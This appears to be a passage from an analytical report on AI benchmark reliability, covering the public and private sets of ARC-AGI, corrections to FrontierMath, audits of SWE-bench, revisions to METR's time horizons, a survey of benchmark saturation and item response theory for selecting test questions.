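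ARC Prize offered four possible explanations for the gaps: the sets are small, the models had trained on the public tasks, developers had fitted their systems to the public tasks, or the public tasks, which came first, are easier. Small sets could explain the language models' gaps but not icecuber's. Training on the public tasks can't explain icecuber's gap either, because icecuber is a search program that never trained on web text. But its author could have chosen operations that suited the public tasks, or the public set may contain more tasks that brute force can solve. Icecuber's public score is the outlier, since it scored about 20% on the private set in 2020 and 17% on the semi-private set.

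The gaps for icecuber and Greenblatt's system differ by 23 points, about three standard errors, so the table does not fit a public set that is easier by the same amount for every system. The public set could still be somewhat easier, since the gap for Greenblatt's system has a margin of error of 11 points. ARC Prize has since concluded that it is. Under its current testing policy, it expects higher scores on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks and accepts a new result if the two scores are within 10 points.

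All five systems kept their rank, but the gaps between them changed. Icecuber's lead over Claude 3.5 shrank from 18 points to 3, while the lead of Greenblatt's system over icecuber grew from 3 points to 26.

Another problem was that the 100 private tasks were reused as the leaderboard for four competitions between 2020 and 2024. ARC Prize estimates that contestants received about 10,000 scores on them. In the worst case, that much feedback would make a 100-question test worthless. The 2024 winners, a team called the ARChitects, scored 53.5% on the private tasks and 56.0% on the much newer semi-private ones. This rough comparison shows no sign of overfitting, but its standard error is 7 points, so it could easily miss a moderate amount.

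### ARC-AGI-2: matched on human difficulty

For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize tested candidate tasks on 407 people, who solved 62% of the 13,405 puzzles they attempted. ARC Prize then used the share of people who fully solved each task to sort the tasks into public, semi-private and private sets of 120 tasks each. Average human accuracy on the three sets differed by at most one percentage point, and at least two people solved each task. ARC Prize also looked for pairs of tasks that a single program could probably solve and removed the overlap. This makes the tasks more like independent draws and keeps near-copies of public tasks out of the private sets.

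The competition rules changed too. Contestants in the ARC-AGI-2 competition see their scores on the semi-private set during the contest, but ARC Prize decides the final result on the private set, as in Kaggle's other competitions.

The sets were matched on human results rather than split at random. New tasks went mainly to the private sets, while tasks that were already public stayed public, so the sets differ systematically in age and exposure. Matching can correct only approximately for a difference in difficulty, because between two and ten people attempted each task. With five people per task, the measured average for a set of 120 tasks would have a standard error of up to 1.8 points, so two sets that match within one point could really differ by two or three.

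Tasks that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for models, as Recht and colleagues found with their rebuilt CIFAR-10 test. ARC Prize reduced this risk by also using results from existing AI systems and by removing tasks that brute-force programs had solved in 2020. But results from early 2025 systems may not show which tasks will be hard for later systems.

### An expected difference of one point

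ARC Prize expects scores on the three ARC-AGI-2 sets to differ by less than one point, assuming no overfitting. This is the systematic difference between the sets. Any one system's scores on two of the sets will usually differ by more, because a score of 75% on 120 tasks has a standard error of about 4 points.

Suppose a system scores 76.1% on the public tasks and 72.9% on the semi-private ones. The gap of 3.2 points is more than three times the expected difference and might look like overfitting. Its standard error is

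√(0.761 × 0.239/120 + 0.729 × 0.271/120) = 0.056, or 5.6 points.

The gap is therefore 0.6 standard errors, with a 95% interval from about −8 to 14 points. The two scores are consistent both with no overfitting and with overfitting that raises the public score by 10 points.

ARC Prize still requires the two scores to be within 3 points of each other before it accepts a new result on ARC-AGI-2. If chance error is as large as the formula suggests, about 59% of systems with a true score of 75% on both sets would miss this limit by chance, as would about 29% of those with a true score of 95%. Matching the sets on human difficulty makes the scores agree somewhat better than this, but only to the extent that human difficulty predicts which tasks a model will fail. To detect a real 3-point gap at 75%, each set would need at least 1,600 tasks.

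ARC-AGI-1 scores were not a useful guide to ARC-AGI-2 scores, even though the sets within ARC-AGI-2 were matched to one another. In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 model at its medium setting scored 53.0% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and 3.0% on those of ARC-AGI-2. The ARChitects' system fell from 56.0% to 2.5%, and icecuber from 17.0% to 1.6%. ARC Prize treats scores below 5% as noise, so these results can't show whether the systems ranked the same on both versions. The two versions share a format, but the ARC-AGI-2 tasks combine several rules or apply them in sequence.

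### ARC-AGI-3: different on purpose

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grid puzzles with small turn-based games, which ARC Prize calls environments. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and gets no instructions, so it has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by acting. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, scores each level by comparing the player's number of actions, a, with a human baseline, h:

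level score = (h/a)²,

with a cap on the credit for beating the baseline. A model that uses twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that uses ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more.

There are 25 public environments, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private. The public ones are only a demonstration. According to the launch paper, the private environments are much harder for both people and AI, and they share few game mechanics with the public ones.

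The makers had come to believe that privacy no longer protected the earlier versions. A private set stops a model from memorising the answers, but if its tasks come from the same source as the public ones, a developer can prepare for them without ever seeing them:

1. The developer has a model write new tasks in the style of the public ones.
2. The model tries to solve them, and a program checks its answers.
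3. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers.
4. The developer repeats the cycle, if necessary for millions of tasks.

By the end, most private tasks will resemble something the model has practised, so it can solve them with little of the adaptation to new problems that ARC-AGI is supposed to measure. Because this practice raises both public and private scores, comparing them won't reveal it.

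As evidence that this had happened, *ARC-AGI-3* cites a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2. The prompt contained grids of numbers and mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor any colours, yet in its reasoning the model used the benchmark's colour code, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta. This shows that the model had trained on ARC-AGI material, which is unsurprising because the public tasks are widely available online. It doesn't show that Google generated lookalikes, or how much they would have raised the score. Better evidence that the method can work comes from the 2025 competition, whose winners openly trained a small model on generated tasks and reached 24% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-2. However, they also trained it further during the test, so the generated tasks may account for only part of that score.

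### The test of specialised harnesses

The makers also worried about harnesses, the software around a model that controls what it sees, what it remembers and which tools it can use. Researchers working with ARC Prize built harnesses around three public environments. ARC Prize then tested them on the full public set, most of which the researchers had not seen. On a variant of one environment, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University, but on another environment it scored 0% with or without the harness.

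The two examples show that a harness can determine whether a model succeeds in one game and have no effect in another. *ARC-AGI-3* draws a stronger conclusion, that success on familiar environments doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones. Neither environment is among the three that the researchers worked on, so the 97.1% looks like a success on an unfamiliar game. Both environments are also public, so the test didn't compare public scores with private ones.

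Such all-or-nothing results make an average over a few environments very uncertain. If a model scores near 0% or near 100% in each environment and averages 50%, the standard error is 10 points for 25 environments and 6.7 for 55. The 95% margin for the difference between the two sets' scores would be about 24 points. Even if ARC Prize had split the environments at random, the public score would have been only a rough guide to the private one.

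### What the public score is worth

ARC Prize never puts public scores on its official leaderboard. It shows why with a program that scores 100% on the public environments by replaying human players' moves. The makers' decision has a drawback for developers, who still need something to practise on. One prize-winner in the mid-2026 competition told ARC Prize that results on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard scores.

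It isn't clear which set is harder. The launch paper describes the private environments as much harder than the public ones. In its later testing policy, ARC Prize describes the public environments as harder than the semi-private ones, expects higher semi-private scores, and accepts gaps of up to 15 points. The scoring rule may partly explain the difference between these descriptions. If people need more actions to finish a level, the baseline rises and a model may also use more actions without losing credit, so models won't necessarily score lower on games that people find harder. The makers tested hundreds of people but don't seem to have predicted the direction of the gap.

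Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* notes that ARC Prize publishes results by environment only for the 25 public games. With only an overall score for the private games, outsiders can't easily tell whether those games are generally easier or a few easy ones raise the average.

ARC Prize also tracks the gap over time and treats narrowing as a possible sign that the semi-private tasks have leaked. This can work even when the sets differ in difficulty, as long as the difference stays the same for successive models. But it becomes uninformative as both scores approach 100%, because any gap then has to shrink.

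### Scores in late 2026

At launch, none of the four leading models that ARC Prize tested scored more than 0.5% on the semi-private environments of ARC-AGI-3. In November 2026, one scored 100%. The table shows some of the scores in ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
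| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.5% | 89.2% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |

Scores on the first two versions of ARC-AGI would have poorly predicted scores on the third. GPT-5.6 scored higher than Gemini 4 Argon on ARC-AGI-2 but about 90 points lower on ARC-AGI-3.

Part of that difference comes from the test conditions. ARC Prize now uses two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The provider adapter uses the developer's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to condense long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra's best score in September was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the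 ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the standard harness. The fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

The choice of harness can also change the ranking. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard harness, 81.2% to 70.3%, although GPT-6.2 has the higher score in the table. Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with the adapter and 49.8% without it. A prediction about hidden tasks therefore has to specify the harness as well as the set.

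Entries in the offline competitions have improved quickly too. Faisal reports that the best score on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, and the winner of the ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56%.

The private environments did not stay difficult for long despite differing from the public ones, but that doesn't refute the makers' argument. Models may have become much better at learning unfamiliar games. Developers may also have trained them on many kinds of generated games, which could have prepared them for both the public and private mechanics. A private set that differs from the public set guards only against preparation based closely on the public examples. We can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

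### Two uses for hidden tasks

Hidden tasks that match the public ones are well suited to testing whether leaks or tuning have inflated a public score. They also let developers estimate their hidden score by running the public tasks themselves. Hidden tasks that differ are better for testing whether a model can handle problems its developers didn't prepare it for, which is what ARC Prize wants to know. The case for ARC-AGI-3's design is strong for that purpose, but the design can't show whether a public score is inflated, because a drop from the public to the private score could come from overfitting or from the change in the tasks' source.

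A benchmark could serve both purposes by having two hidden sets, one split off at random from the public tasks and one deliberately different. For ARC-AGI-3, though, the random split would be a weak check for overfitting. With 25 all-or-nothing games in each of the public and randomly split hidden sets, the margin of error on the difference between the two scores would be over 20 points for a model scoring 80%, so the comparison would catch only severe overfitting. A more precise comparison would require many more games, and each has to be new and tested on people.

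Comparing scores on the semi-private and fully private sets might provide a partial check for leaks, since ARC Prize describes both as parts of one private set. If they are equally hard, a much higher score on the semi-private set would suggest a leak. But ARC Prize tests commercial models only on the semi-private set, so nobody can make this comparison for the models at the top of the leaderboard.

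## What happened to scores when benchmarks were revised

Benchmark makers sometimes correct or extend a benchmark and run some of the same models on the new version. Comparing the two sets of results shows how well the old scores predicted the new ones, but this evidence is observational. Makers tend to revise a benchmark when scores approach its ceiling or when someone finds flaws. They often change several things at once, and they choose which models to rerun.

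The effect of a revision is clearest when the benchmark's makers regrade stored answers with a corrected answer key, because only the key can change the score. If they run the model again instead, chance and any new settings also affect the score.

### FrontierMath: errors in 42% of problems

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Epoch AI, the research group that runs it, keeps almost all of them private. When *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) announced the benchmark, mathematicians had reviewed every problem, and a second review of a random sample had found errors in about 1 in 20.

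That estimate was far too low. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Version 2 followed in June. The table is based on the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Tier 4 contains the hardest problems.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
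| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 |

Epoch AI corrected or removed 147 of 350 problems (42%). *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board and the ranking of models stayed similar. We would expect higher scores if the old version had marked correct answers wrong. For example, several models had correctly solved one public problem as written, but the key gave the answer to the problem its author had intended.

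Epoch AI's announcement doesn't give before-and-after scores for individual models. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's blog post that draws on secondary leaderboards, gives them for two systems on Tier 4. GPT-5.5 rose from 35.4% to 72.5%, and Google's AI co-mathematician rose from 48% to 75.6%. Digital Applied attributes most of GPT-5.5's gain to the corrections.

We can check this against the number of faulty problems. Epoch AI scores models on the private problems. Tier 4 had 48 of these in version 1 and has 41 in version 2, so GPT-5.5's old score was 17 correct answers out of 48. If it got no credit for any of the 19 faulty problems, it solved 17 of the other 29, or 59%. If it solved the corrected problems at the same rate, its new score would also be 59%. Even if it solved all 12 corrected problems and its other answers stayed the same, it would reach only 71%.

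The corrections can therefore explain about 24 points of the 37-point rise without special assumptions. Chance differences between runs or a change in test settings could account for some of the rest. For the co-mathematician, the same calculation predicts a score of 23/29, or 79%, so the corrections are enough to explain its new score of 75.6%.

This also shows why the ranking could stay the same despite so many errors. If no model gets credit for faulty problems, each model's score is roughly its accuracy on sound problems multiplied by the share of problems that are sound. Every model then loses about the same proportion of its score, and the order doesn't change unless the faulty problems would have favoured particular models. The gaps between models are less stable. The co-mathematician stayed ahead of GPT-5.5, but its lead shrank from 12.5 points to 3. It had also run without the usual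 limits on computing power in version 1, which may explain part of its original lead.

*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists smaller revisions that Epoch AI had already made. In November 2025, Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens, the units of text they read and write, because more models were running out. It reran only some recent, high-performing models, so a comparison between those and older models can't separate the effect of better mathematics from the effect of more tokens.

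In January 2026, Epoch AI fixed two Tier 4 problems. The first had a fault in the marking program, so Epoch AI regraded stored answers and found that five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had solved it. The second had a fault in its wording, so Epoch AI reran it for every model that had scored above 10%, and only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it. Each problem was worth about two points, so these corrections could matter when leading models had similar scores.

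### SWE-bench Verified: strict tests and leaked answers

SWE-bench tests whether models can fix real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, the model gets a description of the issue and the code as it was before developers fixed it, and its changes have to pass tests that it can't see. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a version with 500 tasks, chosen from 1,699 that software engineers had reviewed, with three engineers on each.

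By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations or to flaws in the benchmark. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks.

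The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was that the tests required a particular implementation. In one task, they required a function called "get_annotation", a name that didn't appear in the description. In another 18.8% of tasks, the tests checked features that weren't in the description. One task's description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a code change that fixed three.

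The 59.4% applies only to the tasks that o3 often failed, and amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the full benchmark. If these were impossible to solve fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, not far above the best score of 80.9%. The audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks, where it might have found tests that were too easy to pass.

Some models seem to have passed unfair tests because they had been trained on the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 points on the full benchmark. In one of these tasks, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the approximate version of the software that had introduced the parameter.

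OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, for up to 15 turns each. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. This shows that some tasks had leaked, but OpenAI didn't report how many tasks each model reproduced this way, so nobody can use the experiment to correct the scores.

Strict tests lowered scores on SWE-bench Verified, while leaked answers raised them, possibly by different amounts for different models. FrontierMath's scores rose after its makers fixed it, but OpenAI did not release a corrected SWE-bench Verified. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where its search for leaks had found fewer and milder cases.

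### SWE-bench Pro: broken tasks and a score of 80%

SWE-bench Pro was meant to have longer and more realistic tasks. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited it in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these to be broken, while software engineers, five per task, judged 249 to be. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of all the tasks were broken and stopped recommending the benchmark.

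A score of 80.3% means that the model passed 587 tasks. By the engineers' count, only 482 tasks are sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Weak tests can explain many of these passes, because they let incomplete fixes through. Engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks.

That leaves at least 36 passes on tasks whose main fault was something else, such as strict tests or missing requirements. The model may have guessed the missing details or remembered them from its training data. Some of these tasks may have been less broken than the engineers thought. Even by the agents' lower count, the model passed at least 56 broken tasks, and weak tests could explain about 30 of those passes.

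OpenAI's audit doesn't report how scores or rankings would change without the broken tasks. Removing tasks with strict tests would tend to raise scores, and removing those with weak tests would tend to lower them. The rise from 23.3% to 80.3% is too large for the broken tasks alone to explain, but it isn't a reliable measure of how much models improved at sound tasks.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, doesn't report the share of tasks an agent completes. It reports a time horizon, which expresses the agent's ability as the length of the tasks it can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

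1. Human experts attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. If it has no reliable time for a task, it relies on an estimate.
2. The AI agent attempts each task several times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time.

The curve is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))),

where t is the human time for a task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is five hours and β is 0.6, for example, the 80% horizon is only about 30 minutes. An agent with a five-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for five hours, because agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

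In January 2026, METR replaced its original measure with Time Horizon 1.1. It removed 15 of the 170 tasks, added 73 and changed the definition or estimated human time of 53, so only 102 of the 228 tasks in the new version were unchanged. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had measured human times for only five of the 31. METR also replaced the software that runs the tests.

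METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. It skipped some because they were no longer available and others because they were not near the frontier when released. The table shows seven of the models that have estimates from both versions.

| Model | Old 50% horizon | New 50% horizon | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min | +55% |
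| o3 | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1 h 26 min | 1 h 41 min | +18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 min | 60 min | +7% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |

All seven models kept their rank. Most of the new estimates fell within the old 95% intervals, but those intervals were wide. Opus 4.5's ran from under two hours to 21 hours.

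METR also tried to separate the effect of the new software from that of the new tasks. On the old tasks, the new software lowered Opus 4.5's horizon from 289 minutes to 270. Adding the new tasks raised it to 320. The software had no consistent effect across the five models METR compared this way. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, while o3's fell from 94 to 78.

### How small changes altered the trend

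The longest horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so METR describes progress by their doubling time. For models since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days in the old version to 131 in the new one. Estimated annual growth therefore rose from about 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold, although no model had improved in the meantime.

A calculation with just two models shows how this can happen. Opus 4.5 came out 986 days after the first GPT-4. The doubling time between them is

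986/log₂(later horizon/earlier horizon).

The doubling time is 172 days with the old estimates of 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 and 289 minutes for the later model, and 151 days with the new estimates of 3.5 and 320 minutes. Most of the change comes from GPT-4, because its estimate fell by 35% while the later model's rose by only 11%.

METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty from the old ones. The new doubling time is just inside the old 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. But that interval describes how much the result would vary with an entirely new set of tasks. The two versions share most of their tasks, so chance should have changed the result less than the interval suggests. The two trends are also based on slightly different sets of models.

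The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. METR had not re-estimated the horizons of GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and used the old values in both trends, so this agreement is weaker evidence of stability than it seems.

The choice of starting year affects the estimated growth rate more than the revision does. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay about the update, estimates growth of about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. But the old version's doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, which already implied tenfold growth a year. The new version shortened it to 89 days, or about 17-fold growth a year.

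Trends over very short periods are even less reliable. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, compared with about five for Opus 4.5, which came out two and a half months earlier. That implies a doubling time of two months. However, the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If we treat the five hours as exact, the doubling time could be anything from 20 days to two and a half years.

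### The correction of March 2026

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model. The fitting procedure had included a penalty on steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. This tended to raise the 50% horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones. Removing the penalty cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less, although the agents' results on the tasks were the same as before.

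A 20% error in a model's horizon matters a lot when judging whether the model can handle a day's work, but less when estimating a long-run trend. In the two-model example, cutting the later model's horizon by 20% would lengthen the doubling time from 151 days to 159.

METR also tested other choices that it considered just as reasonable. Different curves lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. With the usual curve, an agent's horizon can fall when it succeeds at more tasks. When METR counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve became steeper and dropped sooner on long tasks, where there was little data to constrain it.

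Another check removed the 34 public tasks and kept the private ones. Most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR had not chosen the public tasks at random. They included all five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems that involve optimising something, and these caused almost the entire difference. METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result. Contamination could also cause such a drop, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR notes that Opus 4.6 is generally good at optimisation.

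### Which parts of the trend are robust

A later reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that it affected individual horizons more than the trend. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the ratio between an early model's horizon and a late model's.

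The Time Horizon 1.1 revision changed the trend more because it moved early and late models in opposite directions. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) offers a possible reason the early estimates were so unstable. Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for AI hardly increased with human time. Both GPT-4 estimates are in this range, where a small change in success rate can move the horizon a long way. A rise from 3 to 30 minutes therefore represents much less progress than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

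The larger set of tasks soon became too easy. METR (2026) described it as nearly saturated in February and warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement. For example, METR's staff considered none of the new AI evaluations that models designed to be useful. A long time horizon on tasks that a program can mark therefore may not predict how well a model does work that a human must judge.

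### A survey of 60 benchmarks

These revisions are only a few cases. Akhtar and colleagues looked for broader patterns in 60 text benchmarks. They measured how crowded each leaderboard was at the top, using an index that compares the gap between the first and fifth models with its chance error:

saturation index = exp(−((s₁ − s₅)/SE)²),

where s₁ and s₅ are the two scores and SE is the standard error of their difference. The index is close to 1 if the gap is small compared with chance error and close to 0 if it is large. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, with an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of these reached 0.9.

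To keep very large benchmarks from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions in the usual standard error formula with its square root. Suppose the top model scores 94% on a 1,000-question benchmark and the fifth-best scores 92%. Their formula treats the benchmark as if it had about 32 questions and gives an index of 0.91, while using all 1,000 questions would give 0.05. In the survey, which sorts benchmarks into five saturation categories, only 18% stayed in the same category after this change, although their order remained similar. The figure of 29 therefore depends heavily on the formula, while the order of the benchmarks is more reliable.

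The index also does not distinguish saturation from stagnation. Five models scoring between 40% and 42% would produce an even higher index value than five scoring between 92% and 94%, because chance error is larger in the middle of the scale.

Akhtar and colleagues found that older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated, though the simple trend was not statistically significant. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because of how the saturation index is calculated. More questions reduce the standard error, which lowers the index for the same score gap.

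### Whether private test data helps

Akhtar and colleagues found that the private benchmarks in their survey were about as saturated as the public ones. They conclude that benchmark makers shouldn't rely on private test sets alone to prevent saturation. However, their sample had 56 public benchmarks and only four private ones.

We can test how much four benchmarks could reveal. Suppose that none of the four private benchmarks had been highly saturated, so that all 29 highly saturated ones were public. If 29 of 60 benchmarks are saturated and we pick four at random, the chance of getting no saturated ones is

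(31 × 30 × 29 × 28)/(60 × 59 × 58 × 57) = 0.065.

Even this perfect record would not be significant at the 5% level. The index contains more information than a yes-or-no category, but an average of four values is still very uncertain. The index runs from 0 to 1, and if its standard deviation is 0.35 in both groups, the 95% margin of error for the difference between their averages is about 0.36, so the survey could have missed a large benefit.

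Crowding is also a different problem from inflated scores. If leaked questions raised the scores of all five leading models from about 70% to 80%, the gaps between them would stay the same and the index would barely change. If only the top model had seen the questions, the gap would widen and the benchmark would look less saturated. The survey therefore can't show whether private data protects scores from contamination.

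Keeping a benchmark private is unlikely to prevent saturation if models really get better at the task. Akhtar and colleagues list ARC-AGI among the benchmarks that had remained unsaturated despite long exposure, but leading models have since come close to the maximum score on its first version. Privacy also makes errors harder for outsiders to find. Epoch AI had published only 12 of FrontierMath's 350 problems, so hardly anyone else could check the rest.

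## How evaluators choose questions that test the limits of a model

When the leading models all score near the top of a benchmark, evaluators usually replace it with a harder one. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester of AI models, dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from its index in September 2026 because models had saturated it. But difficulty alone doesn't make a test useful, because a question that every model gets wrong can't separate two models any more than one that every model gets right.

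In *Benchmark Factory*, Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026) describe a system that builds coding benchmarks from past changes to Meta's own software. As a check on the system, they deliberately built a test too easy to distinguish between models, using 57 trivial tasks that each changed at most five lines in a single file. Four models of different strength passed between 91% and 95% of the tasks, and any two models differed by at most three tasks.

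### How much one answer tells

An item response model gives the chance of a correct answer from a model's ability and a question's difficulty. In the two-parameter version, that chance is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty on the same scale, and a is its discrimination, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. When θ equals b, the chance is one half.

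The information in an answer measures how precisely it locates θ:

information = a² · P(1 − P).

The formula compares a signal with its noise. The signal is the rate at which P rises with ability, aP(1 − P). The noise is the variance of a right-or-wrong answer, P(1 − P). Squaring the signal and dividing by the noise gives a²P(1 − P).

When a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly (P = 0.5), its answer provides 0.25a² of information about its ability, where a measures how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. At P = 0.95, the answer provides 0.0475a², about a fifth as much. Information adds up across questions, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total. With a = 1, 100 questions at P = 0.5 give a standard error of 0.2. Matching that at P = 0.95 takes about 526 questions.

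Discrimination (a) matters even more, because it is squared in the formula for information. Doubling a gives as much information as having four times as many questions. Guessing reduces information. If a question has four options and random guessing is right 25% of the time, the information at θ = b falls from 0.25a² to 0.15a².

A model can score near 50% on uninformative questions if half of them are trivial and the other half impossible. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, comes close to this. It grades whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's change to their code. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Subtracting each smaller set's results from the larger set's gives a score for each third of the tasks. The table compares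 Opus 4.8 with Kimi K2.6, the best open model at the time, with gaps calculated before rounding.

| Tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K2.6 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easiest | 87% | 79% | 8 |
| 50 in the middle | 55% | 28% | 27 |
| 50 hardest | 13% | 4% | 10 |

The middle third does most of the work. Chance error is larger there too, but if we treat the scores as simple pass rates, the gap is still 2.8 standard errors, compared with 1.0 on the easiest third and 1.7 on the hardest. (Lu and colleagues report each model at its best reasoning setting, which may differ between the sets, so the thirds are approximate.)

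### Paying experts and screening their questions

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) both commissioned questions from experts and threw out those that current models could solve. According to Epoch AI, the exam has 2,500 questions in over 100 subjects, written by nearly 1,000 specialists. Scale AI, a data company that built the exam with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

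The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that writers had to test each question on several leading models of the time, such as GPT-4o and o1, before submitting it. Every model had to fail an exact-answer question, but one model could get a multiple-choice question right. Writers made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers.

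The allowance for multiple choice makes sense. Suppose four models guess on a question with five options. The chance that at least one guesses correctly is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, so a rule that allowed no correct answers would reject most of the questions that no model understands. The chance that two or more guess correctly is only 18%.

Because such screening raises the share of questions with wrong answers in the answer key, HLE paid people to report mistakes after its release. It also looked for questions that a model answered correctly only with web search, checked these by hand and removed the ones whose answers were easy to find.

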